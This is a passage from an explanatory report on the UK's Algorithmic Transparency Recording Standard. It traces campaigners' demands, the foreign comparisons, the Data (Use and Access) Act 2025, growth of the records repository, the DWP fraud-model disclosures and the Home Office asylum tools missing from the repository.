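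Yet PLP reports a consensus that French public bodies fall short of these obligations. It attributes this to a lack of sanctions, poor awareness of the law and disagreement about what counts as an automated system. Public bodies also tend to say that a human supervises everything. But the law allows an information commission, CADA, to impose fines for some breaches, so sanctions may instead be too limited or too seldom used.

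CADA has also accepted the argument about gaming that defeated PLP in Britain. It decided that the family benefits agency did not have to release the source code of its current fraud detection model, but that past versions could be disclosed. This compromise is sensible where a department has changed its model substantially, but less useful where the old and new versions share most of their criteria.

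The Canadian and French cases do not show that a statute produces compliance. Canada had a detailed form and a central website but no duty that outsiders could enforce. France had an enforceable duty, but PLP could find no central repository there, and public bodies lacked guidance on what to publish. PLP argues that by adding a statute to the ATRS, Britain could have both a central publishing system and an enforceable duty. This is plausible, but neither country had tested that combination.

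The EU came closest with its AI Act, which lawmakers approved in 2024. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems and specifies what it must contain. It was too new for PLP to judge how it worked in practice. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only officials can see, so the public would learn little from the database about a tool like the Home Office's.

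In the United States, a 2020 presidential order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. A 2023 study that PLP cites found that nearly half had not done so, including some that researchers knew were using machine learning. Japan relied on voluntary principles, and PLP found their effect hard to measure.

PLP made four recommendations to the UK government:

1. Public bodies should notify people when an automated tool has made or supported a decision about them.
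2. They should explain the tool's part in the decision without waiting for a request.
3. The law should require them to submit ATRS records.
4. Wherever people deal with an automated tool or feel its effects, the public body should mention the ATRS and link to the repository.

The French and Canadian rules support the first two better than the third, because they show that governments can write notice and explanation duties that cover assisted decisions. In 2023 PLP had wanted a compulsory ATRS to include more operational detail, but here it praised the form's clarity and recommended no changes to it. The detail would now come mainly in the explanation to each person. The four recommendations also left out the specialist regulator that PLP and other groups had called for in a joint statement in June 2023, although weak enforcement was a problem in both Canada and France.

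### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Lord Clement-Jones tried again soon after the election, introducing a private member's bill on 9 September 2024 to require impact assessments and the adoption of transparency standards (Parallel Parliament, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2024). The bill has not become law.

The government then introduced its own replacement for the lost data bill, as Computing's *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers* reported. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a minister, presented it to the Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate*. She had put her name to Amendment 74 eight months earlier.

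Peers raised the ATRS during a debate on 16 December 2024, as Lord Holmes of Richmond records on his website. The government published the ATRS scope and exemptions policy the next day. At a later stage, Lord Clement-Jones told the House, "We have not returned to the fray on the ATRS", but insisted that a statutory framework was necessary (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill*). The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in 2025 without that framework, so the mandate still rests on policy.

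Most of the argument about automation concerned clause 80, which rewrote the rules on automated decisions. Holmes lists PLP among nine organisations that shared concerns about it. The clause introduced the Article 22C safeguards but limited them to decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes assisted decisions.

Peers had tried to close this gap in the earlier bill. Baroness Jones, then in opposition, had proposed extending the safeguards to decisions based "solely or partly" on automated processing. Lord Clement-Jones had proposed that the test for public authorities be whether the decision might have been different if the official had not considered the system's output.

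If the Home Office's sham-marriage tool marks a couple's case red, and an official then reviews the case properly and opens an investigation, Article 22C does not apply. It might well have applied under the Clement-Jones test, because without the red mark the official might never have looked at the couple. They would still have had to show that an investigation was a significant decision.

According to Lord Clement-Jones's account of the committee stage, Baroness Jones argued as a minister that predominantly but not solely automated decisions already involve meaningful human oversight. He replied that the bill did not clearly define meaningful human involvement. Her argument explains why someone subject to such a decision may not need a right to human intervention, but not why they should have no right under Article 22C to be told about the software or to contest what it contributed.

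She also argued that data protection law already required organisations to follow the Equality Act. Lord Clement-Jones thought this was not enough to prevent discrimination and wanted compulsory bias assessments, especially in the public sector. The sham-marriage case only partly supports his argument, because the Home Office had carried out an equality assessment but not published it.

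## Since July 2024: how far departments have complied

Departments missed the first deadline under the new requirement. The Conservative government had committed to publishing details of the tools used by the 16 largest departments by 31 July 2024. Labour won the general election at the start of that month. Jones (2024) complained on PLP's behalf, in *Accountability in AI decision-making*, that the date had passed with "no updates to the database". In late August the government was still promising to publish "shortly". Jones wanted Labour to honour the commitment and then put the standard into law.

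PLP was especially critical of the DWP. After the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, took up PLP's concerns in 2023, the department promised to publish an analysis of bias in its automated systems. But its July 2024 annual report discussed machine learning only in general terms. PLP's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* concluded that the department had "failed to deliver on its promise of transparency".

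The repository grew very little that autumn, which gave PLP its first evidence of how departments responded to a firm instruction. By October departments had known about the requirement for eight months, and the change of government can explain a delay of only a few weeks.

### How the repository grew

The first large batch of records came on 17 December 2024, the day the government published its scope and exemptions policy. DSIT's press release, *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*, lists 14 records. Seven ministerial departments published nine of them, but the DWP published none. Five other bodies, including Network Rail, published one each.

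Many of these tools carried little risk for individuals. The Department for Business and Trade uses one to predict which companies export goods, so that officials know which ones to offer help. Others were chatbots and a pension calculator. The Home Office's only entry was more significant because the tool, judging by its name, routes visit applications by complexity.

Records of tools with more serious effects followed within weeks. A February 2025 opinion article in Computer Weekly, *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, picked out three. One helps the DWP decide claims for employment and support allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose health limits their work. Another predicts which schoolchildren may end up outside education, employment and training, and the third informs offenders' sentences and licence conditions.

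In May 2025 officials reported on the Data in government blog that over the previous few months they had published 26 records from central departments and their arm's-length bodies. They had also published ten from devolved administrations and local government, which were not required to take part. Camden Council, for instance, disclosed a tool that identifies tenants falling behind on rent. Officials also released a fourth version of the form, with clearer prompts and separate questions about the data used to develop a model and the data it uses in operation.

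The fullest later account, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), reports 125 records in April 2026.

| Date | Records in the repository | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | PLP and the other signatories of the joint letter |
| Before 17 December 2024 | About 9 | Implied by Trendall's later count |
| 17 December 2024 | About 23 | The earlier nine plus the 14 new records |
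| February 2025 | 47 | Computer Weekly |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 | Data in government |
| May 2025, in a later progress report | Over 70 | Government Digital Service |
| April 2026 | 125 | Trendall |

The counts are mostly consistent, but Trendall writes that all but nine of the 125 records appeared after the start of 2025. That can't be right, because departments and other bodies published 14 in December 2024. Nine is probably the number that existed before those 14.

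The requirement worked better than the voluntary scheme, which had produced seven records in over two years. It did so without a statute, which is evidence against PLP's early assumption that only legislation would get departments to publish. But measuring compliance requires knowing how many tools should have a record, as well as how many do.

The Government Digital Service's roadmap for digital services reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025, and that this provides "a full picture" of the use of algorithms in central government services. That is too strong, because the claim leaves out arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department identified after March 2025. It also depends on each department having found all its own tools and applied the exemptions correctly, which nobody outside government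 has checked.

PLP's TAG Register, which has 55 entries, cannot supply the missing total either. The repository now has more than twice as many entries, but the two lists differ in scope. The register concentrates on tools used in administrative decisions, while the repository also includes the Met Office's supercomputer for weather forecasting. A department could publish dozens of records like that one without disclosing any of the tools PLP was looking for.

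### The DWP's list of planned tools

The DWP had no records in the repository at the start of 2025. At the end of January the Public Accounts Committee criticised the DWP's use of machine learning, and the department insisted there was nothing to worry about, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

The DWP is one of the departments with the most to disclose. On 29 January, almost a year after the government announced the requirement, someone used FOIA to ask it for a list of the AI tools it planned to put in the repository, any document setting out its timetable for disclosure, and any assessment of why it had not complied. The department said it held the list but would not release it, and that it held no such timetable or assessment.

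The DWP published its first record on 10 February 2025, for the ESA tool. It withheld the rest of the list under section 22 of FOIA, which exempts information that a public body already intends to publish, but only if it is reasonable to make the requester wait. The DWP argued that every record had to pass internal checks, that releasing information early could mislead people, and that it was entitled to publish when it chose. It also blamed the delay on changes in government operations, which the Information Commissioner took to mean the 2024 election.

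The Commissioner ruled against the DWP on 24 September 2025. In its *Decision notice* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office accepted that the DWP meant to publish the records and could reasonably check them first. But the requester had asked only for the names of the tools, some of the tools were already in use or close to going out to tender, and the DWP had set no date for the remaining records. The Commissioner held that an indefinite wait was unreasonable and gave the DWP 30 days to disclose the list, apart from the tool it had already published.

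The DWP told the Commissioner that, to its knowledge, DSIT had made no public statement about timescales for publication. This seems to conflict with a written parliamentary answer of 14 May 2024, to which Jones had traced the 31 July deadline. Perhaps the officials handling the request didn't know about that answer, or thought the deadline had lapsed with the previous government.

The case helps PLP's argument for a statutory duty. The Commissioner could order the DWP to release a list of names but not to publish the records themselves, and even the order for the list took almost eight months.

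### What the DWP's records contain

On 28 July 2025 the DWP minister Andrew Western told Parliament that the department was committed to publishing details of its algorithms under the standard (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025). By April 2026 the department had published 12 records, about a tenth of the total. One of them, which campaigners had long requested, covers the model used to look for fraud in applications for Universal Credit advances.

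An advance helps people with living costs while they wait for their first instalment of the benefit, and they must repay it. Since 2021 the DWP has used a machine learning model to score applications for advances before paying them. Applications with the highest apparent risk go to an official, who reviews the information and approves or declines them.

According to Trendall, the record mostly repeats what the DWP had already released. The department redacted 17 fields, including the quantity of data, how it collects, processes and stores the data, and its sharing agreements with other organisations. It cited section 31 of FOIA for all of them, on the grounds that the information could help people commit fraud. That argument is plausible for the factors that raise a person's score, but it is harder to see how knowing the quantity of data would help someone commit fraud.

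Two other documents gave more detail about the tool. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, the DWP's permanent secretary, Sir Peter Schofield, disclosed that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. Officials had rejected around 7,000 applications that it flagged. By comparison, the DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. Schofield added that the department's wider controls had indirectly prevented far more fraud. Caroline Selman, a senior research fellow at PLP, said the small saving raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

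The second document was a fairness analysis, which the DWP published in July 2025 after pressure from campaigners. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although officials rejected the referred applications at an equivalent rate for both groups. It was also more likely to refer people aged 35 and over, even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it.

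The finding on age is the clearer sign of a fault, but the nationality gap can still be harmful even if rejection rates are equal. Suppose the model refers 20 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 40 of 1,000 in another, and officials reject half the referrals in each. Twenty people in the second group then go through an extra check before getting their money, compared with ten in the first. Amnesty International also said in evidence to the committee that the DWP could not test for bias by race or gender because of how it had designed its data systems.

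The record for the advances model therefore gives much less operational detail than PLP demanded. A claimant could find out that a model had probably scored her application and that an official made the decision. In 2024 Jones complained that the factors behind a flag were unknown, and the record does little to change that because it is heavily redacted and largely repeats old information.

The ESA record is more useful in at least one respect. Computer Weekly reports that the DWP says an agent reviews each case after the tool suggests a match, but acknowledges in its risk assessment that agents might simply accept the suggestion. A welfare adviser could use this to ask how carefully the agent had reviewed a client's claim. These are only two of the 125 records, both from one department, so they can't show how detailed the rest are.

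### Two asylum tools with no record

In June 2026 Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* identified two Home Office tools that did not appear in the repository. Both use GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, and Asylum Policy Search lets caseworkers ask questions about the country policy documents they rely on. The Home Office fully rolled out the search tool in July 2025 and the summarisation tool in April 2026.

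Caseworkers decide the claims, but they read these tools' output first. If a summary leaves out an episode of persecution, the caseworker may never consider it. Pilot evaluations found that 9 per cent of the summaries were too flawed to use, and 23 per cent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the output. According to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check the output against the original material. It also does not tell applicants that it is using AI in their case, so they cannot correct a summary of their own interview.

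The Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, had published a legal opinion that they are probably unlawful. The gap in the repository exists whether or not that opinion is right. The policy requires a record for a language model that summarises consultation responses, and a summary of an asylum interview is likely to matter much more to the person concerned.

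Both full rollouts came after the March 2025 cut-off in the Government Digital Service's progress report, which might explain the omission. But the policy requires a record from the pilot stage, and the Home Office's own explanation suggests that testing was under way before the cut-off. It referred to the pilots when explaining why it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, which dates from February 2025. The department may also have considered the tools exempt or outside the policy's scope. The repository does not show which explanation is right.

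A record might not have given asylum applicants the operational detail they needed. For a tool built on a general language model, much of that detail is in the prompt, the written instructions for what the model should include in a summary. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt for the summarisation tool. Applicants' lawyers would still have learned from a basic record that the tool existed and what human review was supposed to take place.

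### PLP's assessment and the government's plans

PLP's view of the standard had softened a little by April 2026. Selman acknowledged the growth in records, including the DWP's, when she spoke to Trendall. Her main concern was now exemptions. The ATRS takes its exemptions from FOIA but not the right to complain about them, so departments risked "marking their own homework".

Anyone can try to get round this problem by asking for the unredacted record under FOIA, then going to the Commissioner if the department refuses. But the requester has to know that the record exists, and the DWP case and PLP's 39-month fight over the sham-marriage criteria suggest how long it could take. Selman also wanted public bodies to settle what they could publish while still developing a tool, so that outsiders would not need two years of scrutiny to get an answer.

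PLP's report *Missing Pieces* judges the system as a whole more harshly. According to the summary on PLP's *What we do* page, the current mechanisms for finding information about public bodies' use of AI and automation leave people unable to scrutinise or challenge decisions that affect their rights. This criticism covers more than the ATRS, and even a complete repository would address only part of it, because it would not notify the individuals affected.

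Another PLP project, funded by the Nuffield Foundation, looks at what information lawyers need to challenge an automated decision in court, and when they need it. Researchers will first map existing cases and interview lawyers, people involved in litigation and public officials. They will then compare what those people need with what the ATRS, FOIA, data protection law and the duty of candour provide, and test reform proposals in workshops. The project could fill a gap in PLP's case, because PLP has long called for more detail without establishing which details matter most in a legal challenge.

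PLP has said little in public about departments' compliance since Selman's interview. Its chief executive, Shameem Ahmad, signed a joint letter to the Prime Minister on 1 December 2026, but the letter is about AI regulation in general and does not mention the ATRS.

The government planned to extend the rollout to the remaining arm's-length bodies. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service began offering public bodies tailored sessions to help them map their tools and write records. In March 2026 it evaluated whether the records improve public understanding and trust. According to its short description of the evaluation, officials analysed published records and drew lessons for future reporting. The description gives no results and doesn't mention asking members of the public what they thought, and it is hard to see how officials could measure trust without doing so.

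Responsibility for AI policy moved in the summer of 2026, when a new Prime Minister took office. On 20 July, Kanishka Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence, working jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which describes these changes, refers to DSIT as a former department. The Government Digital Service had been part of DSIT, and its roadmap lists the service's Algorithmic Transparency Team as the contact for the standard. In its description of the changes, the committee does not say which department took over that team.

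In its report of 14 September 2026, the committee called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions for organisations whose AI systems damage human rights. Its summary does not mention the ATRS. Outsiders could complain to a regulator with such powers about a missing record, but only if the bill also made publishing records a duty. The government's reply was due by 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which Ahmad signed.
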